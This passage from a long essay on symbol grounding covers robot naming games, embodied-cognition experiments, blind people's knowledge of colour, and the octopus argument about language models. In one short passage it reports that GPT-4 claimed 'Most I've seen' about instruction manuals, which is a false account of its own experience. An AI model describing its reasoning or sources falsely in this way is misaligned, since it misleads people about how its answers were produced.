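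1. The speaker turns its camera until it finds a part of the board with at least two clear shapes, and sends the hearer the location so that both cameras face the same spot.
2. Each agent divides its own picture into objects and measures them on several channels, such as horizontal position and shade of grey, each running from 0 to 1. The cameras stand about a metre apart, so the two sets of measurements never quite match.
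3. The speaker chooses one object, the topic, and looks for a category that fits the topic and nothing else in view. Agents make categories by cutting a channel in half, which gives "left" and "right", for example, and they can halve each half again. They add cuts when they can't tell a topic apart from its neighbours, and drop categories that turn out not to be useful.
4. The speaker sends its best word for the category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables.
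5. The hearer looks up the word, finds an object that fits, and points at it by aiming its camera.
6. If the hearer has picked the topic, the round succeeds. If not, the speaker points at the topic, and the hearer works out a category that would have singled it out and stores the word with that category.

A computer simulation of the game makes the numbers easier to follow. It has only two agents and no cameras, so both receive identical measurements. The scene in round 500 contained three rectangles. The table shows four of the six channels.

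| | Horizontal position | Width | Darkness | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle 0 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Rectangle 1 (topic) | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| Rectangle 2 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Gap between topic and nearest other | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

Agents in this simulation always used the channel on which the topic stood out most, which here was darkness. The category "0.5 to 1 on darkness" fitted rectangle 1 and neither of the others. The speaker's word for this category was "pokuneso", and the hearer had linked the same word with the same category, so the round succeeded.

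After each round the agents adjust their scores, which are also between 0 and 1 and record how well each pairing of a word and a category has worked. After a success, both agents add 0.1 to the score of the pairing they used. The speaker also subtracts 0.1 from the scores of its other words for that category, and the hearer subtracts 0.1 from the scores of its other meanings for that word. After a failure, both subtract 0.1 from the score of the pairing they used.

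Early in the simulation, after 100 rounds, one agent had a score of 0.9 for "pokuneso" meaning dark, and the other had 0.8. Suppose they had played the round above with those scores, with the first agent as speaker. Success would have raised the scores to 1.0 and 0.9, and failure would have lowered them to 0.8 and 0.7. If the speaker also had a competing word for "dark" with a score of 0.4, success would have lowered that score to 0.3. The speaker is therefore more likely to choose a successful word again, which gives the word more chances to succeed. In a large population, this feedback lets one word replace its competitors, although no agent can see what another has stored.

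### Agreeing on the object without agreeing on the meaning

The hearer finds out only whether it picked the right object, not which category the speaker had in mind. Steels gives the example of a triangle that is lower and further left than the other shape on the board. The speaker calls it "lu", meaning low. The hearer, new to the word, stores it as meaning left. They can play the same scene repeatedly and succeed every time. If every low shape they met were also on the left, they would never discover the difference.

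The difference shows when a scene has two shapes on the left. The hearer can't tell which one "lu" refers to, so the round fails. The speaker then points to the shape, and the hearer adds "low" as a second possible meaning. Later rounds help the hearer choose between them. *Crucial factors in the origins of word-meaning*, by Steels, Kaplan and colleagues, describes something similar with real cameras, following the word "bozopite" over 250,000 games. Its meaning wavered between "large" and "wide", because large shapes are usually wide, until the agents had seen enough tall, narrow shapes to settle on one.

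People have the same problem. Steels points out that a colour-blind driver may stop at a traffic light because the top lamp is lit, while her passenger thinks of it as the red one. They agree about when to stop, so the difference rarely matters.

### What happened in 1999

The first public run lasted about four months. Steels and colleagues report 400,000 games with cameras, played by a population that grew to just under 2,000 agents. Visitors to a website could launch agents and teach them words. The population produced about 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but only about 100 words stayed in frequent use. The eight most important were for colours and positions, such as "red", "green", "left" and "up". Words for very fine differences in shade did badly, because a shape's shade changes with the light and the viewing angle, so a word that worked for one camera often failed for the other.

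The results also depended heavily on pointing. Sometimes a camera was knocked out of position and pointed at the wrong shapes, and the resulting errors destroyed the shared vocabulary. Steels and Kaplan had already varied the reliability of pointing in an earlier simulation, with 20 agents and 10 meanings. No vocabulary formed while pointing was very unreliable. One formed after pointing became reliable, and the agents went on understanding each other when it became unreliable again. So the agents needed something other than words to establish what the words meant, but they needed it much less once they had a vocabulary.

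### Did the designers put the meaning in?

Steels has claimed that work of this kind solved the symbol grounding problem. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi object that the designers supplied the semantics in advance, so the agents did not produce it themselves.

By their own account, the designers programmed the agents to cooperate and follow the script of the game, gave them all the same sensory channels and the same method of forming categories, and let words pass between them without errors. They add that nobody had yet explained how shared scripts for interaction could arise. The agents were also limited in how they could form categories. An agent could find out that dividing light from dark at 0.5 was useful, but it could not have drawn its first line at 0.6.

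If any built-in equipment counts as semantics supplied in advance, then human words are not grounded either, because babies are born with eyes and an interest in other people. The objection would be more serious if the designers had decided what the words were about, as Winograd did when he tied "red" to a feature of the blocks in SHRDLU. Steels and his colleagues did not do that. No line of their program linked "pokuneso" with dark things, and a second run would have produced different words and perhaps a preference for different distinctions. Steels added English labels such as "dark" for readers, and the agents would have picked out the same rectangles without them. The agents kept using "pokuneso" for dark things because it had led hearers to the right object, and according to teleosemantics, meaning depends on this sort of history.

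The objection is stronger when it comes to purposes. The agents had no use for a dark rectangle, and a round counted as a success only because the designers had said so. The agents' words may still refer to things, as with Floreano's robots and their "food", but the experiment leaves out most of what people use words for.

The claim to have solved *symbol* grounding also seems too strong because symbols combine by rules, and these words did not. An agent might use "malewina" for a shape that was high up, far to the left and not very red, but no part of "malewina" meant "high up". Zubek and colleagues notice the same limit in a later version of the game, in which agents named colours. The agents came to share a set of colour categories by talking, although no set was "correct" to begin with. But their signals had no internal structure, so the model does not explain how a language gets such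 structure. By Deacon's standard, the robots had a set of learned labels, which is more than vervets have, but they did not have a language.

### Joining a language that already exists

Children don't have to invent a vocabulary, because adults already have one. Steels also simulated newcomers learning an existing vocabulary, in a simpler game in which the hearer is told the meaning directly. Twenty agents first agreed on words for 20 meanings. Then, every 1,000 games, a new agent that knew no words replaced an existing one. The vocabulary was still the same after newcomers had taken nine of the twenty places. When an agent was replaced every 100 games, fewer games succeeded, but success recovered when turnover slowed again. The robots' second public run, in 2000, had the same problem at first, with too many newcomers for a shared language to form.

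A child faces a harder version of the hearer's problem in the guessing game, though Steels does not offer the game as a realistic model of how children learn. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined an anthropologist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but also "animal", "white and furry" or "I'm going that way". A child has far more channels to choose from than the robots, which had about six.

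Joint attention helps narrow the choice. Two people are in joint attention when they attend to the same thing and each can tell that the other is doing so. If a toddler is staring at a cup and her father looks at it too and says "cup", she has good reason to connect the word with something about the cup and not with the window behind her. The robots had a crude substitute, in which the speaker sent the hearer the coordinates of the spot to look at.

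Even when a speaker and a listener look at the same thing, a new word can have several possible meanings, as "lu" did for the robots. Steels mentions that a child may use the word for an orange for any small round object, such as a ball or a doorknob. Her mother may then say "No, that's a ball", which rejects one word and supplies another. Correction can also come without anyone meaning to teach. If the child asks for the "orange" when she wants the ball, and gets a piece of fruit, she learns something about how other people use the word. The people around her already agree with one another, so their corrections are mostly consistent, whereas the first robots had to learn from partners who knew as little as they did.

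### Language as something people live in

A child's surroundings include cups and other people's ways of talking about cups. In *Language and other artifacts*, Sinha (2015) argues that a language is itself a niche that people depend on and sustain by using it. He calls it *biocultural* because inherited abilities and learned practices both maintain it.

The idea comes from a theory in biology called niche construction, which stresses that animals change the environments that select them. Beavers build dams, and their descendants live in the ponds. Sinha's earlier article *Language as a biocultural niche and social institution* mentions horses, whose hooves suit open grassland and whose movements help to keep it open. A niche can also consist of behaviour. Young birds learn to sing in an environment that includes the song of adults, and their own song later becomes part of the environment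 for the next generation, just as people learn words from others and then provide them for new learners.

On this account, a child learning to talk is learning to act in a particular environment, much as a young vervet learns to live among trees and predators. Adults also adapt the environment to her by setting up shared activities such as meals and games, and they ask more of her as she becomes more capable. Sinha suggests that infancy evolved as a niche of its own, and that the unusually long childhood of modern humans gave children time for this kind of learning. The earliest remains that show a childhood like ours are about 160,000 years old, but bones and teeth can't show whether long childhoods are linked to complex language, as he hypothesizes.

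Word meanings depend on a language's speakers collectively, unlike the dangers of a forest. Leopards would be dangerous whatever vervets agreed on, but "cup" would stop meaning *cup* if every English speaker stopped using it that way. No single speaker can change the meaning by deciding to, so each child encounters it as a fact about the world.

### Counting as and standing for

Sinha distinguishes two relations that are easy to confuse when people say that a word has a meaning. A twenty-dollar bill *counts as* twenty dollars. Handing over the bill is handing over the money, so the bill doesn't represent twenty dollars that are somewhere else. The printed numeral "20" *stands for*, or represents, the number twenty.

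Words involve both relations. Sinha writes the combination as

[X counts as S and S stands for M] in L.

Here X is a particular sound or mark, S is a sign, M is what the sign conveys, and L is the language. If a Scot and a Texan each say "cup", they make different sounds, but both sounds count as the English word "cup", which stands for cups. But Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary can get very good at recognizing which marks count as the same character, and even which strings count as proper entries, without knowing what any of them stands for. Sinha makes the same point against theories that equate knowing a language with knowing which sentences are grammatical.

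Sinha also sets a demanding condition for using a sign to represent a thing. The user must make it possible for others to recognize both the thing and the fact that the sign stands for it. A vervet that climbs a tree on hearing a bark needn't recognize that the bark is a sign. The robots didn't need to recognize signs as signs either, and a one-year-old may not recognize them as signs. But he allows that creatures can take part in an institution before they understand it, or without ever understanding it. His examples are infants in conversation and horses in horse races.

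The distinction also applies to "I believe that Paris is in France". Sinha extends "counting as" to what people do with sentences, so a sentence can count as a promise or a statement for the people in a conversation. When the hotel receptionist reads "I believe your room is ready" from her script, it counts as a statement of belief, and the guest may complain if the room isn't ready. A chatbot's users can likewise treat its sentence as a statement of belief, but that isn't evidence that the chatbot has the belief.

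### From shared situations to a system

Harnad began with symbols that were connected only to each other and asked how to connect them to the world. Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi and Terrence Deacon reverse the question. They propose that a child's words begin tied to situations she shares with other people, and ask how the words gradually detach from those situations and form a system, a process they call "ungrounding".

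A father says "up" each time he lifts his daughter, and the word may at first be just part of being lifted, like his hands under her arms. Later she says it to get him to lift her. Then she hears it used about a balloon and a cat on a shelf, and learns that it contrasts with "down" and can follow "not". As an adult she will say that prices are up, though nothing is physically lifted. At each stage the word depends less on one situation and more on its relations with other words. In Peirce's terms, it starts out close to an index and becomes a symbol.

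"Ungrounding" is a slightly misleading name for this, because "up" is still connected with lifting. She can still use it to ask for a lift, but people can now also say it when no lift is happening. *Praxis, symbol and language*, a later article by Sinha, describes linguistic concepts as having a "dual grounding", in the organism and in the language system, which fits the later stages better. Something similar happened on a small scale with the robots, which needed reliable pointing to build a vocabulary but could manage with less afterwards. But the robots always had the shapes in front of them, so their words never became as independent of the immediate situation as "up" does.

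This proposal also makes it less puzzling that the words at the core of a dictionary are not especially concrete. Children may learn words such as "not", "more" and "up" through things they do with other people. For example, a child may learn "more", which nobody can point at, by holding out her bowl for another helping.

A text-only language model learns in the opposite order, starting with the finished system of words as recorded in a vast amount of writing. It never experiences lifting or bowls firsthand. Harnad would count that against the model, but an account of how children normally learn what words mean does not prove that there is no other way to learn it.

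### A language model as a kind of library

Language models also have a place in the niche that people have made out of language, but researchers disagree about what kind. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and the political scientist Henry Farrell, with Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, argued in *Science* in 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents. Farrell explained the idea later that year in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, on his site Programmable Mutter.

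Children experiment by dropping things, taking them apart and asking questions, and what they find out can change what they think. People pass on some of what they discover this way, and writing, print and libraries have each made that easier. According to Farrell, a language model belongs with these technologies because it summarizes and recombines what people have recorded, without experimenting itself. It works from fixed statistical patterns in text and has no direct way to update them by trying things out. He adds that such summaries lose detail, as market prices and government forms do, but can still be extremely useful.

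If this is right, a model's sentence about cups has meaning in roughly the way a library book does. Harnad's comparison of models with printed dictionaries leads to a similar view.

Comparing a language model to a library explains how the model can be so informative without having seen anything. But unlike a model, a library can't respond when a reader misunderstands its books. Farrell's description also fits next-word prediction better than post-training, where success or failure at a task changes the model. Whether that counts as contact with the world depends on the task. Running a program and seeing it crash is closer to a child's experiment than pleasing a human rater is.

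### A language model as a partner in conversation

The case for calling a model a participant begins with ordinary use. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a good place to sit by the bank, and it lists bank branches. She replies that she meant the river, and it suggests a bench. This is much like asking a person for the salt, being handed the salmon, and asking again. In both cases, one party corrects the other's mistake and they get to the right object.

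Language models also affect how the rest of the community uses language. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites estimates that models processed at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and that by late 2024 they had helped with about 14 per cent of the text in United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent of the text in companies' press releases. It also cites a preprint which found that words typical of chatbots had become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT appeared. These findings concern text and word choice, and do not directly show whether any word has changed its meaning.

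Liapis and Panagopoulos are interested in how such influence could last. Most phrases a model produces go no further, but people choose to keep some, others copy them, and an institution may put one in a template that thousands of people fill in. Small effects can then build up without anyone deciding to change the language. Suppose one wording has 10 per cent of the uses in some field, and models produce it 60 per cent of the time. If 5 per cent of the field's text each year comes from models and the rest follows the previous year's habits, the wording's share rises to 12.5 per cent after one year, about 30 per cent after ten and about 42 per cent after twenty. The wording turns from a habit into a norm when people start to treat departures from it as mistakes.

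This loop resembles the one that led the robots to settle on "pokuneso", but each robot made up its own words, so the vocabulary came from many independent sources. When millions of people use the same few models, they all choose from a similar set of suggestions.

None of this shows that the models mean anything. Liapis and Panagopoulos say that people do the selecting and correcting, and that they are not claiming AI systems are semantic agents as people are. Influence on usage is also a poor test of whether something means anything, because objects have it too. Sinha describes how calendars and mechanical clocks helped give Europeans the idea of time as something that exists by itself and can be measured. That changed how people talked, but nobody thinks clocks speak a language.

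Being open to correction is a better test, because it separates a chatbot from both a clock and a book. After a failed round of the guessing game, both robots' scores changed, which affected whom they understood later. In a chat, the woman's remark about the river changes the rest of the conversation, but it normally leaves the model's parameters as they were, so the next person who asks about a bank may get the same list of branches. Lasting correction comes when developers use people's ratings, or the results of tasks, to train the model further. This makes a language model an unusual participant in the community. It is far more responsive than a library, but it mostly learns from the community in batches, while a child learns from nearly every exchange.

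The robots also corrected failures differently: one of them aimed its camera at the right shape, whereas a text-only model gets more text. In the simulation with unreliable pointing, agents with a vocabulary could manage with much less non-linguistic help, but they had built that vocabulary by looking at the same shapes, and a text-only model has had no such period. Its words come from people who had one, and the dispute over whether it can inherit their words' reference is about how much that history matters for a system that did not live through it.

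## Action sentences, blind speakers and the role of the senses

The robots built up their words while looking at the shapes on the board, and a child usually learns "cup" with a cup in front of her. Many psychologists think that someone who understands "cup" years later is still partly re-running what it was like to see cups, hold them and drink from them. If understanding always worked this way, a system that had never seen or held anything could not understand the word, however much text it had learned from.

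### Perceptual symbols

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou gave this view its best-known form in *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999). When someone looks at a car, neurons in her visual system respond to its shape, colour and movement. Attention selects part of this activity, such as the response to the wheels, and memory stores a record of it, which Barsalou calls a perceptual symbol. Over time, records from many cars become linked with one another and with records of engine noise and of turning a steering wheel, forming what he calls a simulator. When she later reads the word "car", the simulator partly reactivates the brain areas that were active in the original experiences. It might reproduce the view from the driver's seat for one sentence and the view from the pavement for another.

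Barsalou argued against the idea that concepts are arbitrary internal codes, separate from the systems for perceiving and acting. The simulations he described can be sketchy and unconscious, so people need not see a picture in their heads whenever they read. Simulations can also combine, so someone who knows "purple" and "car" can understand "purple car" without having come across one.

His account can support a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that understanding a word consists in simulation, so nobody understands "kick" without re-using some of the machinery for kicking or for seeing kicks. The weak claim is that simulation often accompanies understanding and may make it richer. Only the strong claim counts against language models, because the weak one allows understanding without simulation.

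Abstract words are an obvious difficulty for the strong claim, because it is hard to say what anyone would simulate for "chance" or "agree". Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, cites an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that a five-word utterance has a 73 per cent chance of containing a word at least as abstract as "idea". Some defenders appeal to metaphor. They point out that people talk about time as if it were space ("Christmas is approaching"), and suggest that people may understand time through what they know about moving through space. Trott finds this promising but doubts that it covers words such as "fun".

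He also mentions that people with aphantasia, who can't form mental images at will, understand language perfectly well. This is weaker evidence against simulation than it looks, because Barsalou's simulations need not be conscious, and Trott knows of little research on whether people with aphantasia show the effects that psychologists attribute to simulation.

### Handing over a pen

In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported one of the best-known experiments supporting embodied understanding. Participants held down a button to display a sentence, then decided whether it made sense. To answer yes, some had to let go and press a button nearer their body, while others had to press one further away. Some sentences described movement towards the reader ("Art handed you the pen") and others described movement away ("You handed Art the pen"). If people understand the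 first sentence by simulating an arm coming towards them, they should be quicker to pull their own arm back than to push it forward. The second sentence should have the opposite effect.

The results fitted the prediction, and the pattern became known as the action-sentence compatibility effect. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the effect was 155 milliseconds, and the average response time was about 1,766 milliseconds. In a second experiment, the effect was 170 milliseconds. It also appeared with sentences such as "Liz told you the story", in which nothing physically moves, so the account seemed to extend to some abstract language.

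Several later experiments found similar effects, but in 2015 Megan Papesh reported that eight of nine attempts to find the effect had failed. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues then ran a much larger test in 18 laboratories, reported in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). Glenberg also took part. The team published its methods and analysis plan in advance, and stated that an effect under about 50 milliseconds, or 2.5 per cent, would be too small to matter and would count as a failure. It recruited 1,492 people and analysed the results of 1,278.

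The procedure came from a later version of the experiment. Participants heard each sentence through headphones while holding down a key, and a grey or black square on the screen told them which of two other keys to press if the sentence made sense. The important measure was the time from the start of the sentence until they let go of the first key. These are the averages, in milliseconds, for the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers:

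| | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement towards the body | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Sentence describes movement away from the body | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The average time was 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions matched. The statistical analysis put the effect between about −0.5 and +0.5 per cent. The six laboratories that tested fluent non-native speakers also found no effect, although they had to discard many more sentences because of errors. No single laboratory found a significant effect.

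Some embodiment researchers have replied that the average hides differences between participants. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper, reports that the results within almost every laboratory had two peaks, with some participants faster when the directions matched and others slower. It adds that the procedure was complicated, since participants had to listen, decide whether to respond at all and check which key to press. These may be good reasons to run a simpler experiment. But the original prediction was that matching would make people faster, so the participants it slowed down don't support the theory unless it can predict who they will be.

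Even if the effect were reliable, its cause would be uncertain. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that many of the test sentences end in phrases such as "to you" or "to Andy". Those phrases alone could prompt a movement, without any simulation of the whole event.

Morey and colleagues interpret their result cautiously. It removes much of the support this kind of experiment gave to embodied theories, but they used only one version of the task, and other evidence does not depend on it.

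### Does the motor activity come too late?

Much of that other evidence comes from brain imaging. In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned people's brains while they silently read words for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The words activated parts of the motor system, although nobody had asked the participants to move while reading. Which parts were active roughly matched the part of the body each word involved. "Kick" activated areas close to those that were active when the participants moved their feet, and "pick" activated areas close to those for moving the fingers.

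Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza objected in 2008 that such findings do not show what the motor activity is for. A reader might first understand "kick" using concepts that are not motor representations, and activity might then spread from those concepts to the connected motor system. They compared this with Pavlov's dogs, which salivated when they heard a bell. That response does not show that the dogs recognized the bell by salivating.

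They also pointed to patients with apraxia, whose brain damage impairs skilled movement. Some of these patients cannot show how to use a hammer but can still recognize and name one. If knowing what a hammer is consisted of simulating its use, losing the ability to use one should impair that knowledge. Mahon and Caramazza still gave the senses and the motor system a role in meaning, suggesting that activity there adds detail to an abstract concept on a particular occasion. This is a version of the weak claim.

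A better test is to interfere with the motor system and see whether understanding suffers. In 2005 Pulvermüller and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the arm and leg areas of the motor cortex while people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Stimulating the arm area made people respond faster to arm words than to leg words, and stimulating the leg area had the reverse effect. So the motor system can influence how people process action words. But faster decisions about whether something is a word don't show that a person without that part of the brain would not know what "kick" means. Trott similarly judges that the research as a whole provides considerable evidence that simulation happens and much less that it is necessary.

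Researchers can also test whether it is necessary by studying people who have never had the relevant experience. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* describes imaging studies in which action verbs activated the left posterior middle temporal gyrus in both blind and sighted people. Researchers often associate this brain region with seeing movement, but in people blind from birth, its activity cannot be a replay of movements they once saw.

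### What people born blind know about animals

John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might repeat the fact while supposing that "yellow" described how marigolds feel to the touch.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how far such ignorance goes. The participants were 20 people blind from birth, 20 sighted people of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people who took part online. In the main task, participants received cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, and sorted them into piles by similarity of shape, skin texture and colour, each in a separate sort. The team checked how often each group had put any two animals in the same pile. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement,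 and 0 would mean no agreement beyond chance.

| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group compared with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted person compared with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind person compared with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How easily sighted people put it into words | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The last row comes from the labels that sighted people gave their piles. The score is higher when people use few words and choose the same ones. For colour they said things like "white" or "black and white", while their descriptions of shape were long and varied from person to person.

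Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly work out what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is, rather than by remembering descriptions such as "flamingos are pink". Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers without anyone describing a robin to her. Blind and sighted people agreed most about shape and least about colour. If blind people relied on remembered descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour, which is the easiest to describe. An animal's kind is not much use for inferring its colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

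The mistakes support this explanation. When asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, which has neither long legs nor a long neck, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, presumably because it is the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. They were also more likely than sighted people to say that sharks have scales, as fish usually do. Here inference was more accurate than sight, because sharks do have scales but they are too fine to see easily.

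Blind participants also shared much of sighted people's knowledge of animals' size and height, but lacked some of the detail. The two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted ones. But individual blind participants agreed with the online group's size ranking much less than sighted participants did (50 per cent compared with 81 per cent), and only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

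The argument against learning from descriptions has a gap, because something can be easy to describe without often being described. Kim and colleagues considered the possibility that people seldom mention animals' colours, but knew of no evidence for it. In a reply, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) used film and television subtitles to argue that sighted people's language is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If they are right, blind participants may have done badly on colour because they had few descriptions to remember. The errors about giraffes and hippos would still be hard to explain without inference.

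Kim and colleagues also concede that they cannot fully exclude Locke's suggestion that blind people can connect descriptions of shape with round or long things they have felt, but descriptions of colour only with other words. Touch does seem to matter. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a preregistered experiment in which participants acted out the meanings of words without speaking. Blind people produced gestures less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but just as often for things people pick up and use. An embodied theorist can therefore say that blind people simulate too, using the senses they have. Colour is harder to explain this way, because people cannot touch or hear it.

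### Why two bananas match and two cars may not

Knowing which colour goes with which object is only part of understanding colour. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked people what colour various objects commonly are, and how likely two randomly chosen examples of an object were to be the same colour. Blind people agreed with each other less than sighted people did about the common colours, but Trott reports that the two groups did equally well at judging how likely two examples were to match. Both expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match more often than two pairs of trousers.

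They also gave similar reasons, explaining the colours of natural things by growth, evolution or the nature of the thing, and those of manufactured things by what people needed or wanted. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black to absorb heat in the cold. Polar bears' fur is not black, although the skin under it is. But this is a mistake about the colour of polar bears and not, as Locke expected, about what a colour word means, because nobody who thought "black" was a texture would give that reason.

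Bedny's group later studied how people judge the number of colours an object is likely to have, which people rarely mention. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people to estimate this number for 60 objects. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes. Having many colours would help one object in each pair do its job, as with a fairy-tale book, but would be pointless or distracting for the other, as with an instruction manual. Both groups gave the first kind more colours, by about the same amount. On average, a blind person's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's.

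Blind participants explained their answers by what the maker was trying to do, for example using bright colours to catch a child's attention. Sighted participants did this too, but sometimes just described the books they owned. So the two groups can reach similar answers in partly different ways, and a blind person can also reason from the maker's purpose about an object she has never heard anyone describe.

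These results make the strong claim hard to defend for colour words. Its supporters can still say that a person who has never seen red lacks part of the meaning of "red". She does lack an experience that most speakers have had. But she can use the word to make true and false statements, correct some of her mistakes and reason about new cases, and it is unclear what the experience would add to her understanding of the word.

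### From blind speakers to language models

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, treat a person born blind as the human parallel to a model without sensors. Both learn from language how things look. One could go beyond this parallel and argue that if blind people can understand "red" without seeing, a language model can understand words without any senses at all.

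This does not follow, because a person who lacks any one sense can still connect words to the world through the others, while a person who lacked them all could not. A blind person who learns that red is the colour of ripe strawberries, and that people call it a warm colour, has tasted strawberries and felt warmth. She can use words she already understands to work out others from descriptions, just as someone can learn from a dictionary after learning enough words outside it. Harnad can therefore accept all these findings as cases of indirect verbal grounding.

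People sometimes cite Helen Keller as a more extreme case. An illness left her deaf and blind at nineteen months, and she later became a well-known author. When she was six, her teacher Anne Sullivan began spelling words into her hand. Keller soon learned to copy the finger movements, but kept confusing "mug" with "water". Then Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other, and Keller, by her own account, realized that the movements were the name of the cool stuff running over her hand. Her remaining senses were enough for her to connect the word with the water when Sullivan spelled it at the right moment.

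Keller told a similar story about "think". She was trying to work out a pattern of beads when Sullivan touched her forehead and spelled the word, and she understood that it named what was going on in her head. A text-only model learns "think" from people's written uses of it, and nobody supplies the word while the model is in the state it names.

A child with no senses could not learn a language, because words have to reach her through her ears, eyes or skin, so no human case removes the senses entirely. Blind people also have needs, move around and live among others who share their interests. Marina Bedny, the senior researcher on these studies, made the last point in a press release, *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (Medical Xpress, 2019), saying that neither blind nor sighted city-dwellers really need to know about lions, but lions are part of a culture that both belong to. Trott warns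 against reading the research as a comparison between blind people and language models, since its purpose is to find out whether understanding visual words requires vision.

The research does support the case for the models in a more limited way, by showing that language carries a good deal of information about how things look, including facts that people seldom state. In *Distributional Semantics*, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) attribute this to people with bodies and senses, who have shaped how words occur together over many generations, so that patterns of use reflect much that a model never experiences.

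Hauptman and colleagues also gave their colour task to a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, and it too assigned more colours to objects such as fairy-tale books. It also gave some very odd answers, for example about scrapbooking tape. It is unclear whether the model used anything like a theory of why people make things colourful, or relied on having learned from far more text than a person takes in. According to figures that Xie and Alanwar cite, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times fewer than a large language model learns from. People therefore have to infer more from less, so similar answers are only weak evidence that people and the model use a similar method.

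The explanations given with the answers also differed. Asked about the instruction manual, a sighted participant appealed to experience, and a blind one reasoned that a single colour would make it easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4's answer began "Most I've seen", as sighted people often write, but it had never seen an instruction manual. Its account of where its estimate came from was therefore false, though the estimate itself may have been sensible.

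## The octopus that learns only from text

A sentence can be false only if it means something, and some linguists and philosophers deny that a language model's sentences mean anything by themselves. Their view puts in doubt the natural judgment that GPT-4 wrote a false sentence when it wrote "Most I've seen" about instruction manuals. The best-known argument for their view is a story about an octopus in Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020.

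### Two islands and a cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate uninhabited islands. They message each other using telegraphs and an underwater cable that earlier visitors left behind. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't visit or see the islands, but it is extremely good at detecting statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and perhaps treats them as roughly interchangeable. But it has never observed the things A and B write about, and it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

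O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. This may work at first, because A and B mostly exchange small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how B got on with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't follow the instructions. But B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A wrote about ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well accept the reply. Bender and Koller say that only A gives the reply meaning, because she assumes it comes from someone with something to say.

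Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and she would discover the deception if she survived. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

Bender and Koller add two simpler cases. One system learns from all the correct Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program run, and then has to run one. Another learns from English text and photographs, without being shown which words go with which pictures, and then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are unfair, but use them to show what is missing from the training data.

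### What the argument assumes

Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is a relation between forms and communicative intents, which are what people use the forms to get across. They write it as

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. M is therefore a collection of pairs (e, i), and to understand e is to work out i. Speakers and listeners do this with the help of an expression's *standing meaning*, the part that stays the same whenever anyone uses it. "It's cold in here" has one standing meaning, but a speaker may intend it as a complaint or as a request to shut the window.

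The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A system that learns only by predicting text receives only form.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the relation.
4. Such a system therefore cannot learn meaning.

People often add that if a system has not learned what words mean, the words it produces mean nothing in themselves. Bender and Koller come close to this claim when they deny that O's messages make sense and say only that A can make sense of them.

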